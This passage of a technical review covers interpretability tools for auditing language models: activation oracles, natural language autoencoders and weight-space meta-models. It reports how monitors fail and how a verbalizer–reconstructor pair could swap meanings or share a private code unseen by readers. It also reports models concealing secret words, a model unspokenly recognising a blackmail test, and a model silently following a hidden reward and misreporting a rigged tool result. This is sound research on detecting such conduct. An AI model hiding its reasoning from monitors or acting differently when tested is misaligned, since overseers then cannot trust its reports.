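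Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's. Needing less data makes the approach attractive for labelling features in bulk. But the explainer learns to reproduce labels from an older pipeline, including their mistakes, and those labels scored only 43.3 in simulation.

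### Reading the activation or guessing the answer

An oracle's correct answer may not come from the target's internal state. Token prediction trains the oracle to recover nearby text, so it can reconstruct the passage and answer from the text, as any reader could. Researchers call this text inversion. The oracle can also answer from its own knowledge or from hints in the question.

PersonaQA, a test that other researchers designed to rule out text inversion, uses facts that are not in the passage. The experimenters fine-tune the target on invented biographies, so that it learns, say, that Maria Silva's favourite food is pizza. The oracle then receives activations from "My name is Maria Silva" and has to name the food. In Karvonen and colleagues' version, accuracy for open-weight models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture, and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.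 Some information came from the activations, but not much, considering that the open-weight targets answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. The best possible score is unknown, because the activations at a name may not contain everything the model can recall later.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, ran harder tests on the published Qwen3 oracles. In one, the target model worked on a problem that was either complete or lacked a necessary figure. The target wrote neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to" in both versions, and the oracle received the activations from these same words. It gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing information.

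They also asked the oracle why the target was about to revise its reasoning. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after they removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text alone. When they edited the earlier reasoning to change the cause of the revision, every correctly updated answer repeated a keyword from just before the activations the oracle had read.

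The oracle's own knowledge confounded another experiment. Qwen models avoid some topics that are politically sensitive in China, and Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle what the target was hiding. The answers looked informative, but an ordinary copy of Qwen given only the transcript did about as well. The oracle sometimes revealed more when its prompt contained no activations, so its training had apparently loosened the model's censorship.

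In one positive result, the researchers pushed the target slightly towards talking like a pirate by adding a vector to its activations. The oracle detected the change at a strength where a language model reading the output did not.

Bauer and colleagues attribute part of the poor performance to how people use oracles. On a similar task about revisions, an oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when it saw only the last activation. When it saw the last 50, it scored 2.10 and beat Qwen3-8B reading the full text. But more activations also make text inversion easier, so it is essential to compare the oracle with a model that reads the text. In one early run, they trained a copy of the model on the same questions with the text in place of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They consider this result too uncertain to be strong evidence. If it held up, researchers could still use an oracle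 to find out what a particular activation contains, but as a monitor it would add little to reading the transcript.

### Wording, confabulation and confidence

Oracles are also sensitive to the wording of the question. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), the oracle read activations from a stretch where the target had already written down its recommendation, which should have made the task easy. It answered "What answer is this model going to give?" correctly in 2 of 16 cases, and "What is the model recommending?" correctly in 7 of the same 16. Only a question that listed the possible answers met the standard the researchers had set in advance. The sample is small, but an oracle's failure to find something means little unless the same question works where the answer is known to be present.

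Errors on yes-or-no questions come partly from a bias towards "No". Bauer and colleagues tested whether an oracle could detect answers that flatter the user. Its answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, but when they compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", the AUROC was 0.83. The bias can't fully explain the weak results of Jakkli and colleagues, because their figure of 0.60 on a related task was already an AUROC.

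Activation oracles often answer open questions vaguely or invent details. Jakkli and colleagues found that 49% of 77 answers were too generic to be useful, and the workshop version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, reports that oracles confidently hallucinate when users push for specifics. On arithmetic problems with answers as different as −8,369 and 138, the oracle kept predicting 10 and 12.

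A reader would therefore like to know how far to trust each answer. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of measuring confidence. Their targets had each learned one of 20 secret words and gave hints without naming it, and the oracle had to name it from the activations. Without activations the prompt would be the same for all 20 words, so no method could be right more than 5% of the time. The researchers sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and computed the calibration error,

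$$\sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\rvert,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall into bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share of those that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. The AUROC measures whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
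| Number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Choice among the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

Each range covers four oracles with between 8 and 27 billion parameters. The confidence scores that the oracles write don't help identify correct answers. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote 100 on nearly every sample but was right on only 22%, a calibration error of 0.78. The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B gave wrong answers higher scores on average than right ones.

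Giving the oracle the list of candidates helped most. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers were outside the list, often generic words such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of those cases, the oracle picked the correct word when it had to choose from the list, so it had the information but didn't give it in response to the open question. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no such list, so the safest option is to sample many answers and trust the ones that recur, which needs no labelled examples. In a similar test, Bauer and colleagues kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of the cases were left.

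### Blind spots from training

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles were worse at uncovering a model's secret when their training activations came from the suspicious model itself. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on the activations of each copy. In the condition with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret.

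Each oracle has a blind spot for its own word. When a target hid both "leaf" and "moon", the leaf oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the moon oracle did the reverse. A simple classifier could still identify the word from the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle. Removing the adapter's changes from layers 18 to 23 restored the most probability to the word, so training had interfered with how the oracle turned its internal state into an answer. A likely reason is that a trace of the word was present throughout the training activations but was hardly ever part of a correct answer, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

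The experiment covers five words and one base model, and the differences were smaller for targets trained to refuse questions about their secret. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* reports a related failure, in which an oracle trained from a model that already had a planted quirk rarely identified that quirk. Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem by training each oracle on the original model and then applying it to modified copies. This requires a version of the model from before the unwanted behaviour appeared, which may not exist if the behaviour emerged during pretraining.

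## Describing an activation in text and rebuilding it from the text

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one network describes an activation in text, and a second network tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilding more accurate. The first network receives only the activation, whereas an activation oracle also needs a question, which can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models and released others for open models.

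An NLA doesn't need a question, which helps when researchers don't know what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the user had written "vodka", the first word that might have hinted at it. The researchers found the same early signs in four other conversations, each with a different language. They suspected faulty training data, then found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language.

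### The two networks

Both networks start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation $h$ replacing one token's starting vector. The researchers first rescale $h$ to a fixed length, which for open models is much greater than that of an ordinary token's vector. They suspect that the extra length keeps the activation almost unchanged through the verbalizer's early layers, until it reaches layers that can interpret it. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$ consisting of four or five short snippets.

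The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one that produced $h$. It reads $z$ without seeing $h$ or the original text, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of $h$. With $AV$ for the verbalizer and $AR$ for the reconstructor, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\big].$$

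The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this loss with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

The researchers scale the activations to length 1, so only their direction matters. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. If a reconstruction has a cosine of 0.9 with the original, the squared error is 0.2. If the activations have a variance of 0.8 around their average, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75$.

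### Warm start and reinforcement learning

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a later-layer activation in place of a token, so training begins with a warm start on summaries. The researchers cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features of the text that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. For a passage on Korean history that broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", the first feature listed was that the dynasty's name needed completing. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Opus was never given the activations, so the summaries are its guesses about what a model would be tracking, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown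 biases.

Reinforcement learning follows. For open models, each step works like this:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used 256 activations with eight descriptions each.
2. The reconstructor estimates the activation from each description, and takes one ordinary gradient step to reduce its squared error.
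3. Each description earns a reward of $-\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2$. The verbalizer's weights change so that descriptions with a better reward than others of the same activation become more likely.

The two updates run in parallel, and the verbalizer's update treats the reconstructor as a fixed scorer.

Because this reward does not depend on readable English, some early runs without a warm start ended in garbled text even though FVE was rising, which was another reason for introducing the warm start. A penalty during reinforcement learning also helps to keep the text readable. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, it measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities for the next token have moved from those it had after the warm start. Writing $AV_0$ for that earlier verbalizer, the quantity to maximise is

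$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(AV \,\Vert\, AV_0),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Bazzani and Mossing used 0.01.

Reinforcement learning raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. With the variance from the example above, raising the FVE from 0.35 to 0.7 would raise the cosine from 0.74 to 0.88. For Gemma-3-27B, the training that raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The trained NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

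### What reconstruction can't check

Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation that makes two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to find the right direction. In that case, deleting the second claim would not worsen the reconstruction, and replacing it with a false one would worsen it only as much as the new wording shifted the result. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the text identifies the activation, but not that the text is right about what the activation does in the model.

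Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related point. Let $\sigma$ be a rule that exchanges texts one for one, for instance by swapping "rewarded" and "penalized" wherever they occur. The verbalizer applies $\sigma$ to everything it writes, and the reconstructor undoes it before reading. Then

$$(AR \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ AV) = AR \circ AV,$$

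so every reconstruction is the same as before and so is the FVE, although a person reading the explanations would get the opposite meaning. No FVE, however high, can rule this out.

The proof concerns what the score can guarantee and doesn't show that training produces such pairs. The warm start begins from ordinary meanings, and swapping words wholesale would also increase the penalty. But Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner that is closer to practice. They started an NLA from implausible explanations, and it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA. Only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard NLA, so training for reconstruction evidently did little to correct the bad start.

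### Hidden codes and copied text

Two networks trained together could also develop a private code. To test for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanations before the reconstructor read them. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their snippets or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Rewriting them for coherence or condensing them to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but both changes also remove information. The tests are good evidence against a code that depends on exact words or their order. They would not detect a consistent swap of two meanings, because the swap would survive translation.

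Copying is another way to get a high score without describing the model's processing. The explanations sometimes quote the text word for word, though they can't reproduce all of it, because they are shorter than 500 tokens and the training contexts are longer. But an activation depends heavily on the last few words, so even a short quotation can raise the score a lot. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that received the activations from 12 neighbouring positions reached about 0.8, and its longest match with the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for their ordinary NLA. Its scores on their other tests did not drop much, so the copying had not yet replaced the useful content. Still, an FVE in the range that NLAs usually reach could come largely from quotation.

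### False claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from explanations and compare them with the text. Many claims were false, and the proportion of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about particular names or quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a source that the text did not mention. Most of the false claims were similarly related to the text.

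The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several positions. They therefore read explanations for themes and give more weight to specific claims that recur.

The reconstructor provides a weaker check. Deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although results for single texts were noisy. Deleting a false claim related to the text also hurt it more than deleting an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the right region of activation space, and that true claims score well because they tend to be closest. They note that all the deleted claims were about the input text. Nobody knows whether claims about the model's processing follow the same pattern.

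Rewarding accuracy directly can reduce the errors. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 score the explanations for accuracy and added that score to the reward. Using this reward throughout training produced explanations that contained fewer false claims but were vague. For a text announcing a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA trained with the accuracy reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement". Adding the reward only for a final 50 steps improved accuracy substantially with little extra vagueness. The main drawback was that the NLA became less likely to report concepts that the researchers had added to the target's activations.

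Researchers need evidence from outside the NLA to support claims about the model's processing. In one audit, Opus 4.6 used a rigged tool that returned 492 for a calculation whose answer is 491, and then reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. A separate method that traces the influence of SAE features supported this account. Šekrst and Geld object that such checks exist for ordinary behaviour but are largely missing for the cases that matter most, such as a concealed objective that nobody planted.

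### Steering with an edited explanation

An NLA also makes it possible to test an explanation by changing it. Asked to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", Opus 4.6 normally rhymes with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, the NLA's explanation already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the explanation, "habit" with "house" and the carrots with cheese. They passed both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the two results, and added it to the real activation:

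$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

When $\alpha$ was large enough, the "rabbit" endings disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The intervention worked cleanly only about half the time. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, though the same replacement worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at a different layer.

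A second experiment is more informative, because adding a vector for "mouse" might only make the model more likely to write "mouse". The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of a token in the formula, then steered the model with the difference between the two rebuilt activations. Odd answers became more common, although the edit contained no number for the model to copy, and a random vector of the same kind had less effect. The shift toward odd answers is also evidence against the swapped meanings in Denamganaï's proof, at least for these two words.

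Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captures one of the model's beliefs about its situation. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice, but point out that a representation of the instructions, or a simple disposition towards certain outputs, would respond to the same vector in the same way. The behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

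### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if the model behaves differently because it recognises them. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to do so and wrote nothing about being tested, but the NLA's explanation of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

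To measure this across many transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each one and had a language model judge the NLA's explanation at each token. They counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. Under this rule, false alarms on 0.1% of tokens would flag about 5% of transcripts. As a control, they used 50 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic. The method flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

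The NLA found a rate of test awareness above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Written awareness exceeded 5% only in the blackmail test. There the NLA found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. But even at tokens next to the written remarks, the NLA's explanations did not mention a test.

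The researchers then checked whether the measured rate changed when they tried to raise or lower the model's suspicion that it was being tested. They added vectors representing being tested to the activations, or subtracted them, and the rate rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations that they steered in both directions. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary use. The rate stayed the same or fell in each, although some of the differences were within the noise.

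Šekrst and Geld doubt that this establishes a belief, because an activation that encoded only the artificial style of a prompt, or the format of a benchmark, would respond to the same changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the numbers are useful for comparing evaluations. They say a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time. They acknowledge that asking the model afterwards might also work, but they prefer the NLA because asking lets the model reconsider the whole transcript, and because the model might not answer honestly.

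### Scores that fall while reconstruction improves

If reconstruction can't establish that an explanation is useful, usefulness has to be tested directly. Bazzani and Mossing, one of whom also worked on the original NLAs, built several such tests for Qwen3-8B. In one group, the NLA describes a few activations from a text, and a language model uses the descriptions to estimate a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For nearly all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read the descriptions than when it read the text itself. The NLA therefore revealed information that the model encoded but did not output when asked. Opus 4.8 inferred much more from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the NLA for this.

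Another test checks whether an NLA's explanation reveals what caused a model's answer. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model chose the marked option, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then had to infer from the NLA's explanation whether it had.

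The researchers followed 12 training runs over 500 steps. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but scores declined for identifying a book's period and for naming a plausible method behind an answer to a mathematics problem. The scores for a blogger's age and for the misleading mark stayed flat. Only two tests, on recovering a secret word and on noticing an injected concept, kept improving for most of the training.

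Bazzani and Mossing suggest that flat scores may mean the activations contain little more of the information, and that falling scores may mean the information is present but contributes less to reconstruction than other details, which gradually displace it. Where scores were still rising, they suggest the NLA may just need better training. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest FVE could therefore give an auditor a worse tool than choosing an earlier one.

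Their improved NLA receives activations from 28 layers of the target, along with a weighted summary of earlier positions, and its training includes the short final phase with the accuracy reward. It beat the ordinary NLA on most of the tests, but not on the misleading mark or the blogger's age. To reduce the computation needed for long transcripts, they also tried describing the average of the activations over a window of tokens. The best window depended on what they were looking for. When Qwen3-8B had invented a result it could not look up, averaging over the invented passage made the invention easier to detect. Averaging made a secret word harder to find, because the word was mostly recoverable from a single position.

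### Arithmetic without written reasoning

The mathematics test matters because an NLA could be most useful where a model solves a problem without writing any steps. On school competition problems that the target must answer immediately, the released NLAs give only hints of the reasoning. When Gemma-3-27B was asked for the slope of a line through two points, the explanation of its last activation before the answer contained the right formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. Explanations this complete are rare. Gemma solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. The explanation at least hinted at a plausible method in 76% of those 45, but it resembled a chain of reasoning in only 16%. Before wrong answers, the explanations hinted at a method 14% of the time. Results for Llama-3.3-70B were similar, and the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was close to useless.

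Even a plausible chain of reasoning steps may not come from the activation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation explanations from the problem alone, and the reconstructor rebuilt the activation as well from the best of ten imitations as from the real explanation. An NLA that could recover the problem might likewise invent steps that lead to the answer.

The reconstructions are also too coarse for details of this kind. When only one number in a problem changed, all three NLAs reconstructed the activations less accurately than a constant guess of their average direction. Qwen2.5-7B's NLA was less accurate than a constant guess even across different problems. A follow-up analysis found that much of this error across problems came from a constant offset. With the offset removed, the NLA was more accurate than the constant guess on more than three quarters of the problems.

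When asked for the smallest $n$ for which $2^n+1$ and $2^n-1$ are both composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The NLA's explanation of Gemma's activation mentioned Carmichael numbers, an unrelated class whose smallest member is 561. Editing out this mistake and steering with the difference made Gemma answer 6. But across 65 problems with similar edits, steering with a problem's own vector corrected 11 answers and steering with a vector from a different problem corrected 10, so disturbing the activation was apparently enough. Steering experiments with NLAs therefore need controls that use vectors from edits to other explanations, as well as random vectors.

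### Telling a true account from a similar false one

People who monitor a model often want to check a specific claim. Denamganaï tested whether the explanations help with this, using the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts, then up to eight false versions of each that altered one or two details, such as changing "trademark" to "copyright". A judge read the NLA's explanation of one activation near the end of the conversation and had to pick the true account.

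The wording can give away which account is the original, so Denamganaï repeated each test with an explanation from another conversation. If $A$ is the share of false accounts that the true one outranks, and $A_0$ is the same share with the wrong explanation, the score is

$$\frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

If the share rises from 0.60 to 0.70, for instance, the explanation has closed a quarter of the distance to a perfect result.

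The judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma using the explanations, and between 92% and 100% using the transcript. It scored 19% for Gemma using an activation oracle's answer to a single general request, and at most 7% for either model using a list of the tokens that the activation most promotes. The explanations were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. When the false accounts described other conversations, the scores for Qwen ranged from 58% to 74%.

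The verbalizer may not cause the whole loss. Methods that compared the accounts with the activation itself also closed no more than about 30% of the distance, so a single activation may lack many of the details. A private code shared by the verbalizer and reconstructor doesn't explain the result. When Denamganaï used the reconstructor from Gemma's NLA on the explanations for Qwen, it did no worse than Qwen's own. Qwen's reconstructor did do worse than Gemma's on the explanations for Gemma, so Gemma's NLA seems to have some conventions of its own, but both NLAs failed the test.

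These accounts all concern the text, which a monitor could read directly. Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which can't be determined from the transcript. A simple linear classifier could detect this from the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of the information. This makes it less likely that Bazzani and Mossing's flat score for the misleading mark is due to information missing from the activation, though their target model and prompts were different. If the activation did contain the information, a longer training run with the same reward would probably not make it appear in the explanations.

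### Differences between two models

NLAs may be more useful for finding out what further training has changed in a model. The obvious input is the difference between the activations of the original model and the modified one on the same text, but an NLA trains only on whole activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore began by testing whether the released NLAs for four open models can interpret sums and differences at all. They used analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", and had the verbalizer describe

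$$h(\text{king}) - h(\text{man}) + h(\text{woman}).$$

At the position of the word itself, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the fourth word, and almost none named the subtracted one. In cases where the description of the third word's activation never mentioned the fourth word, descriptions of the combination still named it 77% to 82% of the time, so the descriptions depend on the vector and not only on a familiar association between the third and fourth words.

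An NLA also has to work on the modified model without retraining. For light modifications of Qwen2.5-7B and the two Gemma models, the FVE stayed about the same or improved. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts related to what the model had learned. The original NLA did not work on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had extensive further training on code.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then looked for secrets in 20 copies of each of the four models, where each copy had learned to conceal a different word. The descriptions of the differences named the secret word for most of them. The best positions were usually in the fixed text before the user's prompt, so an auditor would not need to find a prompt that triggers the behaviour. (A few hits were luck: the NLAs mentioned "book" for nearly every model, whether or not it was the secret.)

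Broader changes were harder to identify. Three other copies of Qwen2.5-7B had learned to give harmful advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports. An agent read each tool's output, wrote a hypothesis about the change, and received a grade from 1 to 5. The average grade was 2.67 with the NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, which combines several simpler methods and needs no training. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. The NLA's descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text, as it was trained to do, and mentioned the important subject only in passing, so the agent mistook the recurring opening for the main finding.

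Further training on differences helped with secret words. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave the NLA an extra reward for naming the correct word in six of the modified models and tested it on seven others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Other models' secret words mostly appeared in less than 2% of descriptions, so the NLA had not just learned to list more nouns. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and the NLA still missed the words that the original had almost never found.

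## Learning functions of a network's weights without human labels

Nearly all the explainers described so far work from what the target did on particular inputs. A meta-model instead takes the target's weights as input. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) reasons that a network's weights and architecture determine its behaviour on every possible input, and that neural networks can approximate almost any function, so one might be trained to turn weights into an interpretation.

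To state the idea formally, let $\theta$ be the target's weights and let $F(\theta)$ be some fact about the target that a computer can work out by itself. Researchers collect $M$ trained networks, which they call a model zoo, and train a meta-model $g$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} L\big(g(\theta_i),\, F(\theta_i)\big),$$

where $L$ measures the error. The hope is that $g(\theta) \approx F(\theta)$ for networks outside the zoo as well. Each training example is a whole trained network, so most early work used tiny targets.

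Most meta-models work in two steps, as Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*. An encoder $\phi$ compresses the weights into a short vector $z = \phi(\theta)$, and a small predictor computes the answer from $z$. The same encoder can work for many questions.

### Answers that a computer can supply

| $F(\theta)$ | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| The weights themselves | The input |
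| The target's output on a query $x$ | Running the target |
| The target's accuracy | Running the target on a labelled test set |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | Records of the training run |
| The class the target learned to recognise | The experimenter who trained it |

Rebuilding the weights and predicting the target's outputs are strictly self-supervised tasks. Predicting accuracy requires labelled test data, but one test set works for every network in the zoo. Training settings and classes need no labelling, but are available only if someone recorded them.

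*Pre-training Meta-models for Interpretability*, a Cambridge master's thesis (Dordevic, 2023), proposes training a meta-model to predict networks' weights before training it to explain networks. A meta-model could learn directly from networks that researchers had already taken apart, with their findings as the correct answers, but such data is expensive to collect. Predicting weights needs no human labels, and a meta-model trained this way first might then need only a few explanations. Dordevic hypothesised that predicting weights is hard enough to make the meta-model capture the information an explanation would need. The thesis could test this only on stand-ins for explanations, such as a network's accuracy, because the labelled explanations did not exist.

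In *Self-Supervised Representation Learning on Neural Network Weights for Model Characteristic Prediction*, Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021) give another reason for learning without labels. A label such as accuracy describes only one property, chosen in advance, and a meta-model trained on it may learn only the few patterns that predict it.

### Feeding in the weights

The simplest method is to flatten the weights into one long list and give it to an ordinary network. For a target with $N$ hidden neurons in a layer, the meta-model's first layer grows with $N^2$.

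A transformer can take the weights as a sequence of tokens instead. Schürholt and colleagues tried one token per weight and one token per neuron. Using one per weight took too much memory for all but the smallest target networks, and using one per neuron gave slightly better predictions. Later work mostly cuts each layer into fixed-length chunks. The transformer also needs each token's position as input, such as the layer's number and the chunk's place within the layer.

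The weights can also be represented as a graph, where each neuron is a node labeled with its bias and each connection is an edge labeled with its weight.

### Permutation symmetry

Both lists and token sequences put the neurons in an order, but the order means nothing to the target. Take a network with two hidden neurons:

$$f(x) = 3\max(0,\, 2x-1) + 5\max(0,\, -x+4)$$

If we list the incoming weights, then the biases, then the outgoing weights, the network is $(2, -1, -1, 4, 3, 5)$. Swapping the two neurons gives $(-1, 2, 4, -1, 5, 3)$. Every number in the list changes, but the function stays the same, with $f(1) = 18$ in both cases. The average of the two lists gives a different function, with a value of 16 at $x = 1$, so similarity between lists is a poor guide to similarity between networks. The swap has to include the outgoing weights, because swapping only the incoming weights and biases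 changes $f(1)$ to 14.

For a layer of any size, let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the neurons. Then

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2P^{\top})\,\sigma(PW_1x + Pb_1) + b_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. A layer of $N$ neurons has $N!$ orderings. For 32 neurons that is about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$, and the numbers for different layers multiply. A meta-model that has learned the right answer for one ordering may give a wrong answer for the others.

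One remedy is to build the symmetry into the meta-model. With a single hidden layer, it can apply the same function $h$ to each neuron's numbers and add the results:

$$h(2,-1,3) + h(-1,4,5)$$

The sum is the same in either order. Deeper targets are harder because reordering one layer's neurons moves the rows of one weight matrix and the columns of the next. DWSNets, a design from 2023, handle this with layers whose outputs reorder along with the neurons, then a pooling step that removes the order. Atkinson considers such designs efficient but notes that most need careful work for each new target architecture.

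Graph networks have permutation symmetry built in because the nodes of their input graph have no order. They can also handle target networks with different architectures, but Atkinson describes them as slow and memory-intensive.

Augmentation is the easiest remedy to implement. Researchers leave the meta-model unchanged and add reordered copies of each target to the training data, with the same correct answer. The meta-model learns the symmetry only approximately, and it learns less from a copy than from a new network. In Dordevic's experiments, adding newly trained networks helped more than adding the same number of reordered copies. But a copy takes almost no compute to make, because it needs no training run.

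(Order is not the only redundancy. In the example above, doubling the first neuron's incoming weight and bias and halving its outgoing weight also leaves $f$ unchanged. Some newer symmetric designs handle this rescaling too.)

### Rebuilding and contrasting

Schürholt and colleagues trained an encoder to produce what they called hyper-representations, using two self-supervised tasks. In the first, a decoder had to rebuild the weights from $z$. In the second, they altered each network twice, by reordering its neurons and erasing some of its weights, and trained the encoder to give the two versions similar vectors. For versions $i$ and $j$ of one network, the contrastive loss is

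$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/T)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/T)},$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, $T$ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other versions in the batch. (The loss uses the vectors after a further small network has transformed them.) It is low when $z_i$ is closer to its partner than to any other network.

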